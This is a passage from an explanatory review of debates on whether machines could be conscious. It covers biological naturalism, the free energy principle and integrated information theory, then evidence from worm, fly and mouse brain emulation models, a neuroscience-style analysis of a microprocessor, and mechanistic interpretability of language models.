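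But the brain can also remove the error by acting. It can hold the prediction at 37°C and make the body shiver until the signal matches, so the prediction works like the setting on a thermostat. Seth thinks predictions of this kind underlie emotion and mood. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, since they track how well the body is doing, whereas vision presents objects in space.

In his account, the need to stay alive extends down to single cells. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer produces outputs but does not produce itself. To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its central quantity is:

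free energy = −ln p(signals) + mismatch

Here p is the probability of the signals according to the organism's model of the world, so the first term measures surprise. Surprise is 0.7 for signals with a probability of one half and 4.6 for signals with a probability of one in a hundred. The mismatch is the gap between the organism's current guess about the causes of its signals and the best possible guess. This gap is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps surprise low, and tends to stay in the states it expects, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees.

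Physicists also use the term "free energy" for the energy available to do work, which living cells draw on through metabolism. Seth suggests that minimizing free energy in metabolism and in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same process, though he says the meaning of this is still debated. Part of his support comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. But the principle ties all information processing to physics, including a laptop's, so it does not set living things apart.

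The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith supports biological naturalism but thinks Seth has given it the wrong foundation. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he accepts that prediction may explain a lot about perception but objects to the larger claim that animals act to make their sensations predictable.

His example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den, ambushing prey. Staying there keeps surprises to a minimum, but no female will come to it, so it has to leave to mate. Suppose a male that leaves has a one in ten chance of fathering 100 young. It fathers 10 on average, while a male that stays fathers none, so natural selection favours leaving. Corals are a different example of the same point. They release eggs and sperm into the sea, and the timing can be good or bad, but the coral never senses the result.

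Seth had already answered an earlier version of this objection. He said that living things must let some things change to keep others the same, so an animal can't stay in a dark room forever. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same, and that the spider in its den is healthy. This is a serious problem for Seth's argument from metabolism to perception, which relies on a single principle at every step. His more modest claim, that emotions reflect how the brain regulates the body, does not need that principle.

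### Rhythms in living tissue

In earlier work, Godfrey-Smith argued that metabolism matters because it gives a living thing a boundary and an activity of its own to keep going, and because its molecular machinery works in ways that other materials can't easily copy. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he adds the electrical patterns of whole brains. Besides sending spikes, neurons have membrane voltages that rise and fall rhythmically, and large groups of cells can do this together. He suspects that these oscillations are part of what makes experience possible. A computer can calculate them, but no program makes the same activity take place inside it.

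Oscillations alone can't be enough for consciousness, because large, regular waves sweep across the brain in deep sleep and in some epileptic seizures, when people experience little or nothing. Godfrey-Smith would need to say which patterns of oscillation matter and show that consciousness follows them more closely than it follows the signals passing between neurons.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) also emphasize how a brain's activity unfolds, but they think the brain does compute. Part of their view, which they call biological computationalism, is that this computation is both discrete and continuous. Spikes are separate events, but they happen within voltages, chemical concentrations and electric fields that change continuously. A digital computer has to approximate these continuous changes with separate numbers.

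A digital approximation may be good enough to predict behaviour. If a neuron's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, 10 bits can record it to the nearest tenth of a millivolt. Noise, which London and colleagues estimated at several millivolts, would often hide any finer detail. Milinkovic and Aru could reply that consciousness depends on the continuous process itself, not on how accurately a program can predict it, though this would make their claim harder to test.

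### Separating what a brain does from what it is

The other parts of biological computationalism are close to Seth's arguments. Engineers keep a computer's software and hardware separate, so the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth argues that there was no evolutionary reason for brains to work this way, and that it may be impossible to separate what they do from what they are. Milinkovic and Aru similarly argue that large-scale brain activity and its small-scale machinery shape each other, so neither can be described alone.

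Seth cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels, who argue that neurons may fire some of their spikes to prevent harmful by-products of metabolism from building up. Such a spike would both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. He also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that the signalling molecule nitric oxide passes freely through cell membranes. An artificial part would have to detect it at an enormous number of places to respond to it as a neuron does.

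A program could include both effects by tracking each cell's by-products and the nitric oxide around it. The examples therefore show that a neuron's chemistry affects its signals and that copying a brain would be difficult, but not that computation is insufficient for experience.

Measurement can help determine whether a brain has separable levels. Suppose a model records a neuron's activity only as "high", but this label covers two equally common molecular states. If the next cell fires 90 percent of the time in one state and 10 percent in the other, the model predicts only a 50 percent chance of firing and loses important information. If the chance is 50 percent in both states, the molecular detail doesn't improve the prediction and can be left out. Seth and other researchers have developed measures of this kind of separability for complex systems. Seth thinks it would be a mistake to assume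 that brains have separable levels, but he doesn't report a measurement showing that they don't.

One of his own examples shows that function and material can also be mixed in nonliving things. The engineer Adrian Thompson used a process like natural selection to design silicon chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on exactly where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures, so their software and hardware were not cleanly separated either.

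Finally, Milinkovic and Aru think the brain's energy limit of about 20 watts has shaped how it computes. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has drawn a related distinction between "immortal" and "mortal" computation. Conventional computation is immortal because a program can outlive any machine that runs it, but keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 takes energy. Mortal computation saves that energy by exploiting the quirks of one piece of hardware, and is lost when the hardware breaks. Seth infers that if brains compute at all, their computations are probably mortal.

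This explains well why brains and computers work differently. It is less clear why using little energy should matter to experience, since a brain that wasted energy would not obviously be less conscious. Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical approaches to consciousness, has argued that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, which would exclude ordinary AI. But Seth points out that an ordinary computer could simulate a mortal computation, and that on some readings of computational functionalism the simulation would be conscious too.

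### The physical pattern of causes

Under the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, too, running the right program is not enough to make a system conscious, but the system need not be alive. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided.

In a simplified calculation, two units can each be on or off, and each copies the other's previous state. The pair's present state fixes its next state exactly, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If the connections are cut and each unit receives random input instead, a unit's present state does not help predict its next one. The separate parts therefore account for 0 bits, and all 2 bits depend on the whole. If each unit instead copied its own previous state, the parts would account for both bits and the integration would be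 zero.

Integrated information is also zero in a network whose signals only travel forward. This quantity is calculated from the cut that makes the least difference to the system. Such a network has no backward influence, so cutting influence in that direction changes nothing. A network with physical loops can score above zero, whatever it is made of.

The calculation applies to the hardware, not to the program. When a computer simulates a brain, the simulated neurons may form loops, but the physical causes are transistors switching under the control of a processor. In 2024 Findlay, Tononi and colleagues applied the theory to small circuits and to a simple computer that reproduced the circuits' behaviour exactly, and found that the computer had a different causal structure. They concluded that a computer might imitate a person perfectly, even by simulating every neuron, without having the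 person's experience.

Derek Shiller raises a related concern that doesn't rely on integrated information theory. If we can divide a system into parts however we like, the water in a bucket might briefly match the organization of a brain. To avoid calling the bucket conscious, a functionalist has to say what counts as a part. Shiller suggests, among other conditions, that a part should play its role through its own causal powers. He thinks current neural network programs don't meet these conditions. A simulated neuron, for instance, is a set of numbers that a processor reads and changes.

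Integrated information theory has the advantage of stating what is sufficient for consciousness, which most theories avoid. But in 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could score higher than a human brain on the theory's measure of consciousness while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but many researchers take this as a reason to reject the theory. Nobody can calculate the score of a real brain either, because the calculation compares different ways of dividing the system, and there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* into two groups.

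### Which machines could qualify

These proposals set very different requirements, and only Seth's strictly requires life.

| Requirement for consciousness | Proposed by | What kind of machine could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal powers equal to the brain's | Searle | Any machine with those powers, which he did not identify |
| Life | Seth | One that is in some sense alive, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds |
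| Certain chemistry | Block, as a possibility | One with electrochemical signals, perhaps using different ions |
| Certain dynamics | Godfrey-Smith; Milinkovic and Aru | One whose hardware has the right rhythms, or the right mixture of events and continuous change |
| Certain causal structure | Integrated information theory | One with the right physical feedback loops, such as a specially designed chip |

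Seth considers a weaker version of his view, in which consciousness needs continuous processes, fields or exact timing that digital computation doesn't supply. In that case, the best candidates for machine consciousness might be neuromorphic chips, whose circuits physically imitate features of neurons. He leans towards the stronger version but says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

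An organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, is a difficult case for Seth. He worries more about organoids becoming conscious by accident than about the next chatbot. They have living cells with a metabolism, but no body to regulate. An organoid should be a poor candidate for consciousness if regulating a body is what connects life with experience, but it may be a good one if living tissue is enough. Seth leaves both possibilities open, so we can't yet use his theory to predict whether an organoid is likely to be conscious.

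### Whether life is the right place to draw the line

Kleiner objects that most of the properties these authors propose are not unique to life. Weather also changes continuously, steam engines regulate themselves without a computer, and every electronic circuit produces electric fields. Self-production is more distinctive, and Seth notes that no machine has fully achieved it so far. But he allows that a living system could be made of something other than carbon compounds, and he would accept a description of life's special properties as finer patterns of organization if physicists or biologists could give one. On this reading, life matters because living things have those properties, and a machine that reproduced them would meet the requirement.

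Seth also points out that every being that most people consider conscious is alive. But these beings also all evolved on Earth, are built from cells and contain DNA. Because these features always occur together, the examples can't show which of them matters for consciousness. Experiments on brains have the same problem. A person whose brain loses its blood supply becomes unconscious in about ten seconds, which shows that human consciousness depends on metabolism. But neurons also stop signalling normally without fresh oxygen, so a functionalist would predict the same result.

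Biological naturalists have to prove different things depending on which claim they make. Godfrey-Smith holds that consciousness depends on activities that only the brain's material can carry out. He rejects the idea that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ only in whether they are conscious. He has to show that other hardware can't carry out the relevant activities, an engineering claim that a new device could refute. Others hold that the material could matter even if everything the system does stayed the same. No device could refute that, but they have to explain how anyone could find out that it was true. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places Seth between strict biological views and functionalism, because he allows that other materials might support consciousness.

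Critics also ask why consciousness should depend on living material when the control of movement doesn't. The neurons that move a leg have the same metabolism, chemistry and continuous voltages as any others, and their function is just as hard to separate from their material. Yet engineers build robots that walk. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues more generally that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference does not show that biology is necessary.

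Block answers, in his interview with Carroll, that some processes can still occur when the mechanism changes and others can't. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but one that carries out the computations involved in freezing doesn't make ice. He doesn't claim to know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

Seth replies that he links consciousness to life in particular because the regulation of the body explains features of experience, such as why fear feels bad. But a robot that monitored its battery and repaired its joints would also regulate itself, and Seth grants that this regulation would be real, though not biological. If regulation explains why fear feels bad, the robot might feel something similar. To rule that out, Seth would have to show that producing one's own living parts explains something about experience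 that regulation alone does not.

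## Whether models built from known parts behave like real nervous systems

If known mechanisms account for cognition, a program that includes them should behave like the animal it copies. Researchers test this by simulating a nervous system using only mapped connections and simple equations, then comparing the result with a living animal. They call such a program a brain emulation if it recreates the brain's internal structure and its behaviour follows from that structure. Schons (2025), who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, summarizes it in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* and considers no existing brain model fully accurate. The comparisons cover only activity and behaviour, so they are evidence about cognition and not about consciousness.

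### The worm's wiring and its signals

Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has yet built a convincing simulation of the worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, an analysis of the map, cautioned that wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

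Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the living worm. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then held the worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, one neuron reliably affected the other. Direct connections made an effect more likely, as expected from the map, but in many directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron had no detectable effect on the other.

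Signals can also take indirect routes, so the team could not simply compare responses with synapse counts. They put the whole map into a computer model, with synapse counts as weights, and used gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Then they stimulated each model neuron in turn. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was poor. The model's R², a measure of fit, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than using the average response for every pair.

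To check whether the synapse counts had given the wrong weights, the team had a computer find the weights and signs that best fitted the recordings, without adding connections to the map. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong weights were probably not the whole problem.

The team then tested 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet in normal worms it strongly activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons whose signals may travel entirely outside synapses, some of them in less than a second.

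This is good evidence that the wiring model failed partly because it omitted a known mechanism. That omission doesn't explain the whole mismatch, since the model also fitted the mutants poorly. The remaining errors could come from the model's assumptions about timing, or from the genetic engineering, which had made the worms much less active than normal. Randi and colleagues also note that diffusing peptides may suit an animal as small as a worm, and that their speed and reach may be more limited in a mammal's brain.

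Randi and colleagues replaced the wiring in their model with the responses they had recorded, which include the effects of signals outside synapses. This model predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring model did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models only a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Without any stimulus, the model's forward neurons settle at a higher level than its reversal neurons, which fits an earlier finding that the worm's network favours forward movement.

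Models of the whole animal have been less successful. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels and a simulated body, and a newer model, BAAIWorm, added feedback between the body and the brain. According to Schons, the simulated worms' behaviour is still limited and often inaccurate. OpenWorm includes far more cellular detail than a point-neuron model, so adding that kind of detail has not been enough by itself to reproduce the animal's behaviour.

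### A fly brain made of point neurons

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm has, but simple models of it have done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's connectome. Each is a leaky-bucket point neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. For each synapse between two cells, a spike raises the receiving neuron's input by 0.275 millivolts if the sending cell is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the cell is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage rises by only about 16 percent of the change in input. To make a resting neuron fire, a single spike would have to arrive through at least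 160 or so synapses, or several spikes would have to arrive close together through fewer.

The team adjusted only one value, the 0.275, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second produced about 80 percent of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The other values came from earlier experiments and models, and software predicted from microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases. The model has no dendrites, neuropeptides or electrical synapses, and its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them.

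The team compared 164 predictions with experiments on flies, and 91 percent were correct. But 106 of the predictions came from a single screen, which tested whether activating each type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 types did, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model was right 95 percent of the time in this screen, identifying 10 of the 14 types with one false alarm. It was right on 84 percent of the remaining predictions, which is a better guide to its accuracy.

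Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. The model also correctly predicted how a grooming neuron would respond to two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, which connect to it through 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group strongly activates it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, which counting the direct synapses would not have revealed.

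These results depend on the wiring. With the real connection weights, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation, but with shuffled weights, they activated it in only 1 of 100. The exact strength of the synapses mattered less. When the team raised or lowered it by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, 88 and 85 percent of the predictions, respectively, were still correct. The model was more sensitive to whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Glutamate usually inhibits in flies, and when the team made it excite instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 percent.

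The model's errors also suggest what it lacks. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the model fly. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which is already silent in the model. The model also does not reproduce the role of a type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved much as they do when Usnea is silent, so Usnea probably relies on these peptides.

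### What the same wiring can do

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let these properties vary between types of neuron. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from the fly's visual system. It had 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strongly a synapse between two types acts. The team used backpropagation to adjust them until the network could detect motion in video clips. They did not fit the model to any recordings of neural activity.

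The researchers trained 50 versions of the model with the same wiring and studied the ten that detected motion best. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the ten versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the cells known as T4 and T5 detect motion.

The team then tested the model without the training or without the detailed wiring, and found that accurate predictions needed both. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the model still predicted responses to light and dark well but could not reliably predict which direction of motion a cell responds to most strongly. Training on the task didn't help much if the model specified only which types of neuron connect, and not the connections between individual cells.

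Two networks can have the same wiring and perform a task almost equally well even when the same neuron prefers opposite directions of motion in each. A type of T4 cell called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some trained models, but it preferred downward motion in others and had no preferred direction in a third group. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the upward and downward groups differed by less than 0.4 percent. Measuring T4c in a living fly would show which group is right and how two types of cell that feed into it behave.

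Wiring probably predicts neurons' activity better when each neuron connects to only a few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network, giving it the original's wiring but not its weights, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the network had 10 percent of all possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80 percent. When the copy also had rough estimates of the weights, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density of connections. A wiring diagram can therefore predict activity poorly simply because it leaves out the weights, even in a machine where nothing else is missing.

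### A fly brain in a virtual body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described its behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", Futurism reported.

The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), makes more modest claims. The virtual fly's brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, with visual input from Lappalainen and colleagues' model. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a few, rather like a steering wheel and an accelerator. Separate controllers, which the team had trained to imitate real flies, turned these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each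 neuron affects the body, and the visual activity had little influence on behaviour. Eon says the results do not prove that the brain's structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Critics argue that the video is weak evidence even for the behaviour it shows. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation research, points out that the body model already contains a walking pattern, so it can turn even a noisy signal into a step. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained a second network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected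 to the body as Eon did might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, agreed that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a fly.

The worm-brained fly shows that walking in a trained body is poor evidence about the brain controlling it, but it does not show that wiring is unimportant in real flies. The question of what the wiring contributes also arises for other trained controllers, such as the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the connectome as its architecture. To answer it, researchers have to compare the wiring with a scrambled version in the same body.

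*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison without training the network. The model has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. It takes its neuron properties from Shiu and colleagues' model. The team placed 20 simulated flies in nine arenas, with 32 odour sources in total behind walls.

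| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with the same number and signs of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from the real wiring, replayed without the senses | 2% |

Success therefore depended on the particular wiring and on feedback from the senses. However, the team designed the link between brain and body, so the network did not have to coordinate walking itself. A fixed rule converts the activity of the leg neurons into forward steps and uses the balance between approach and avoidance neurons to help steer.

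Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, using criteria they wrote beforehand. Seven passed every test, and several of the others failed for identifiable reasons. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre makes a real fly jump, but in the model it could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between them and omits the electrical synapses that carry most of the signal in a real fly. When the team added a connection on each side equivalent to 104 chemical synapses, the signal got through.

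A real fly turns towards the side on which the steering neuron DNa02 is active. In the silent model, DNa02 increased the drive to the legs on its own side, which would turn the virtual body the other way. When the team gave every neuron some random background input, DNa02 reduced the drive on its own side, as in a real fly, although the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold.

The model's smell circuit was much too active. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells, which encode odours in a learning centre called the mushroom body, respond to a given smell. In the model, 68 percent did, and they stayed active after the input ended. Two smells therefore produced almost the same activity, and training the model to avoid one weakened its response to the other just as much. The team fixed most of this problem by reducing the output of one class of excitatory neurons to 15 percent of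 its original strength. Different smells then activated more distinct groups of cells, and learning became more specific.

This repair shows how much a single wrong number can distort the model's behavior, but not why those synapses are weaker in a real fly. They might have fewer receptors, or a mechanism that the model omits might weaken them.

### From flies to mouse cortex

Modellers have much less to work with in larger brains. The table gives the position in October 2025, mostly from Schons's guide.

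| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Largest share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete for nine animals | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Reconstruction under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | More than 100,000 | Complete for two animals | About 1% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Samples of about 1 cubic millimetre | About 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | Small samples | Close to 0% |

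Recordings that cover many neurons are often too slow or too short to capture all of their activity. No connectome yet includes a full map of the molecules at its synapses. For the mouse, modellers also have to fill in most of the wiring with statistical rules about which cell types tend to connect.

In 2020 Billeh and colleagues used such rules to model part of a mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons. They drew on many kinds of physiological data and adjusted the connections until the firing resembled recordings from living mice. They built two versions with the same wiring diagram, one with multi-compartment neurons and one with point neurons, and both produced similar distributions of firing rates.

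This comparison tests cellular detail more directly than the worm and fly models do, because the wiring stayed the same while the neurons changed. It suggests that point neurons can be good enough to predict how often cells in a piece of cortex fire. But the researchers tuned the models to match recordings, and adjusting synaptic weights can compensate for a simpler neuron. Firing rates are also the kind of result one would expect to depend least on dendrites. The models did not have to learn anything, so the comparison could not show whether dendrites matter for learning.

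Computing power is a smaller obstacle than missing data. Schons estimates that a typical digital neuron and its synapses need 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. The low end is near the top of Carlsmith's range, and the high end is about ten times higher. Researchers have run a basic model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, although it ran 120 times slower than real time. Such a model can match the brain's neuron count without reproducing any actual person's wiring.

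### Missing measurements and missing mechanisms

When a model fails, the modeller may have left out a mechanism, given a known one the wrong values, or used an inaccurate wiring map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that, in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, differences between reconstructions of the wiring are comparable to differences between individual flies and break trained models of the circuit. A model that works with one version of the map may therefore fail with another, even though the biology has not changed.

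To find a hidden ingredient through modeling, researchers would have to map an animal's wiring, measure the strength and sign of its synapses and the properties of its cells, and include the known signals outside synapses. If the model still failed in the same way, and better measurements didn't help, an undiscovered mechanism would become a serious possibility. Nobody has built such a complete model, even for the worm. The failures of worm models so far are what we would expect if known mechanisms are enough but many of their values are missing, or if something else is missing as well.

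The model failures that researchers have traced point to electrical synapses, neuropeptides and background activity, all of which a program could include. This is only modest evidence that nothing important is hidden, because researchers usually check known causes first.

The successes have a similar limit, because Shiu and colleagues' model predicts only what happens within about a second of a taste or a touch. If flies stored distances in molecules inside their neurons, as Gallistel's theory might suggest, the model could leave out that store and still predict feeding and grooming correctly. A better test would be to train a fly, map its brain, and check whether a model built from the map shows the learned behaviour. If it did, the wiring and synapses would contain enough of the memory to guide behaviour. Otherwise, researchers could add molecular measurements to the model and see which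 ones restored the learned behaviour.

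## What machines with fully known parts show

When a model of a worm or a fly fails, the cause may be a missing measurement. No measurements need be missing for a computer chip or a language model, because engineers can look up the state of every part at every moment. If researchers still can't explain how such a machine works, the difficulty must come from the way its known parts interact.

If a machine made of simple units has an ability that people once thought required something special, then that ability can exist without it.

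### Neuroscience methods applied to a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulation based on this map runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

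They first simulated brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it to stay on, and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. A researcher who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that the last group included cells specialized for playing Donkey Kong.

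The chip's transistors form small circuits with simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits. Different games use these circuits in different ways, and no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain instruction before its first picture. Of the three, damage to the circuit for that instruction would then stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other game that needed the instruction. Jonas and Kording think such experiments would be more informative if researchers could control exactly what the chip was calculating.

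Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning what makes it fire most, such as a line at a certain angle. To look for tuning in the chip, Jonas and Kording next counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. But the chip's design is known, and none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting brightness. The apparent tuning probably arose because both the chip's work and the screen's appearance change with the stage of the game.

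The analyses of connections were partly right. One algorithm sorted the transistors in part of the chip into types by their wiring and found some real groups, such as transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next. But every transistor on the map is physically the same kind of device, and the groups did not show how the chip runs a program.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether a region's activity can be predicted better from its own past and another region's past together than from its own past alone. It correctly detected that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

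When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of transistors in each region of the chip, they also found rhythms that looked much like brain waves, with different frequencies in different places. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the calculation. Rhythms in a brain may do more than this, but their presence alone does not show that they do, so a theory that gives them a central role needs other evidence.

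Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too far from a chip to a brain. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has three terminals. Brain areas may also be more specialized than regions of the chip, which would make tuning a better guide to a neuron's function than to a transistor's. And the chip was only starting up games, so it never used much of what it can do. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the one that lets us understand a chip. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has no noise, only one kind of transistor and no unmeasured parts.

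The wiring map was still essential to the simulation. Engineers who have the map and know how a single transistor behaves can reproduce everything the chip does. To understand the chip, they also need concepts such as "register" and "adder", which the map doesn't contain.

### Language models

Engineers designed the 6502, so researchers studying it could check their conclusions against a correct explanation. Nobody designed the inner workings of a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Every weight in ChatGPT is recorded, but The Transmitter notes that this hasn't produced any immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

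Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps inside such networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two of the best-understood cases. One is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If the made-up name "Zorvik Plim" appears early in a text and "Zorvik" appears again, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes "Plim" more likely to come next. The other is a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some parts of the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy "Mary" to the output.

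Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced longer chains of steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Single units in such a model often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute network with 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the team could then graph which features influenced which others.

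In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route also led from the Dallas features to "Austin". To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the features for California. The model answered "Sacramento".

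In another test, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed which word was likely to end it. So the model had planned the rhyme, although it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. The team found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the substitute network may not have captured the planning.

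These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to a later review, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Another, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

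Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In October 2026 he argued that single units are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. He thinks, for example, that a well-known unit in an image-recognition network detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. The unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which had looked like an arbitrary mixture. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

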